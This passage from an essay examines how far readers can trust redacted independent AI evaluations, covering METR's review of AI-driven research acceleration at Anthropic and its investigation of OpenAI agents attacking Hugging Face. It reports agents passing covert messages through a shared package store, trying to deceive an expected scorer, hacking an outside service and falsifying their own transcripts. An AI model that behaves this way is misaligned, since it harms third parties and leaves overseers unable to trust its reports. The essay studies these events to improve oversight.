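METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the rate of improvement has doubled, that would mean Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. But Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the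 computers to run them.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic thought the details could help other AI developers move faster.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together with notes in the text, the table covers every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, although METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing the secret. Readers can use the table to find gaps in the argument, but they can't weigh the missing evidence. METR's staff also found that evidence hard to weigh, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

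Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the redactions a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Readers of the public version of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, could not tell how uncertain the company was about AI's effect on the speed of its research. That version described the effect as significant but still short of a factor of two. In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures for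 one indicator to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3 times.

### Three researchers and seven questions at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation began on 29 July 2026, when METR and OpenAI agreed on its terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

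OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

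The agents figured out within hours how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents searched for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this number with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible.

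The investigators established the motive with the help of raw reasoning traces. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help their peers. The investigators also found that agents had learned to falsify parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained commands that differed from those the agent had actually run. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

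OpenAI chose the material for the first visit, which was meant to be the only one. The investigators received about 285 transcripts, just over a fifth of the number they eventually used. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this check, which readers could not have made themselves, they concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

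The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the investigators could not test how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances. The agreed questions did not cover this anyway, nor did they cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI had said that the agents went on compromising its own systems after that date.

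OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details about the main model's training and the length of the transcripts. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

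A fear of distillation does not justify the limit of 30 passages. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 1,000 whole traces to train s1, and another 70 short extracts about a failed test would be almost useless for copying a model. OpenAI's stated reason was intellectual property, which is broader because even one sentence could contain a hint about how the company trains its models. But the public lost less from these redactions than from the narrow scope, because a reader can learn in detail what the agents did in July and still not know whether OpenAI's models are likely to do it again.

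### Why readers should limit their trust

Nobody outside these arrangements can repeat either analysis. Another team would need the same internal data for the Anthropic assessment, and transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long for the Hugging Face investigation. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, and did not notice errors the agents made for some time.

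Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators corrected that account, but they expect that other errors remain. A second team with a different model might catch some of them.

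Redactions can also distort the evidence without making any published sentence false. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally good pieces of evidence about how much a company's rate of progress has increased. Five point to a factor of 3 and five to a factor of 1.3, for an average of 2.15. If the company redacts four of the higher figures, the published ones average about 1.6.

A company can cause this distortion without meaning to mislead. If Anthropic had discovered a way of using AI agents that doubled the number of successful experiments, the discovery would be excellent evidence of acceleration and also exactly what a rival would want to know. Redacting trade secrets would then remove the strongest evidence first. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to redact a figure that shows only how fast a score has risen, because a rival can't learn from it how to achieve the same result.

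When evidence is redacted, readers depend on the evaluator's judgment, so the evaluator's independence matters more. This gives more weight to Gyges's objections to METR's social ties with AI companies' staff and its dependence on Anthropic's permission. Critics could look for bias in METR's analysis if it could publish all its data, but with most of the best evidence removed, they can only ask whether METR's staff are likely to be biased.

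METR's own account of the Hugging Face investigation lends the criticism some support. The investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted theirs. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though METR says it stands by its substantive claims.

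METR has, however, criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it wrote that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. This is good evidence that METR does not simply repeat what a company tells it, but weaker evidence about what METR leaves out, because readers see only the criticisms it chose to publish.

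Anthropic's agreement with the November findings doesn't show that the public can rely on them either. The company's chief executive had already called in September for AI developers to slow down, and evidence that AI is speeding up research supports that call. It also suggests that Anthropic's technology works very well. Readers would learn more about METR's independence from a redacted report whose conclusions the company disputed.

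### What a redacted finding is still worth

METR's main defence is that companies can remove its evidence but not change its conclusions. In the example with ten pieces of evidence, the evaluator would still publish the figure of 2.15. Readers would see that the remaining evidence supported a lower figure, and they would learn why from a note about the redactions.

Such notes work best when they are specific. METR also redacted its 2025 report on GPT-5, and Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions. A reader who trusts that statement loses little by not seeing the material. The notes on the Anthropic assessment are less reassuring because the missing evidence did matter in that case.

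A simple calculation shows how doubts about an evaluator reduce the value of a finding without destroying it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has doubled its rate of progress. A fair evaluator would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not, so a report of one would raise the reader's estimate to 80%. Now suppose the reader also sees a 30% chance that the evaluator is so biased that it would report a doubling in any case. The chance of such a report is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 if the doubling happened and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 if it did not, which gives

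$$P(\text{doubled}\mid\text{report})=\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.44}\approx 0.66$$

The reader has learned something, but only about half as much as they would have from an evaluator who was certain to be fair. Publishing the evidence would let other people find out whether the evaluator was biased.

Readers should also compare a redacted report with what they would know without it. Without METR's work, the public would know only that Anthropic estimated the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack, but without METR, outsiders would have had no independent check of the agents' reasoning. Both companies deserve some credit for giving METR access. But this comparison justifies a redacted audit only where a fuller one was impossible, and it can't show that a company needed to remove as much as it did.

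### Ways to make redacted findings easier to trust

The easiest improvement would be to state a reason for each redaction. In a letter of 27 November, the British committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White replied with one general reason for all of them. Anthropic could instead label each gap as, for example, a training method, a quantity of computing power or a product plan, and METR could add whether the missing evidence had raised or lowered its estimate. A few labels might themselves reveal a secret, and the two organisations could combine those into a broader category.

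If the company gives the reasons for its redactions, readers still have to take its word for them. A second evaluator could read the full report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. In the calculation above, if the reader trusted the second evaluator no more than the first, and the second independently reached the same conclusion, the estimate would rise from 66% to 79%. A single evaluator who was certain to be fair would raise it only slightly higher. The gain from a second evaluator would be smaller if the two used the same methods or had the same friends.

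METR similarly read the passages withheld from the public when it reviewed Anthropic's March report on sabotage risk, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026). OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but CrowdStrike worked as an adviser to OpenAI.

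A second evaluator would be more convincing if neither the company nor METR chose it. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger group of auditors who are more independent but see less. An auditor from the larger group could read one full report on Anthropic's premises without becoming an embedded evaluator. That auditor would also need to check a sample of the original data, because any mistakes METR made in collecting it would otherwise go unnoticed.

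The full report could also go to a public body. When Anthropic turned down the British committee's request on 4 December, Byrne replied the same day that even if Anthropic had a case for not publishing commercial secrets, it could still show them to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is strong because Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR, though Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians is more likely to leak it than a few evaluators are. A regulator with technical staff and a legal duty of secrecy would be a safer place for it, and METR could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report so that nobody could alter it later without detection. But giving the regulator the report helps only if its staff have the time and skill to read it.

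Delayed release suits secrets that lose their value over time. A training method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and if the company's rate of progress has doubled, a year now brings as much progress as two did before. The remaining passages of reasoning from the Hugging Face attack could probably be released even sooner, once OpenAI has checked them for hints about training. But the public may need the evidence now. If AI is speeding up the development of its successors, evidence from October 2026 may come out too late to affect any decision about the models it describes.

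Delaying publication therefore works better for the supporting details than for the conclusions, which METR already publishes immediately. Companies also have a reason to extend a delay when the evidence is embarrassing. Anthropic and METR could prevent this by setting the release date before the next assessment begins, when neither knows what it will find, and by requiring Anthropic to justify any extension to someone outside the company.
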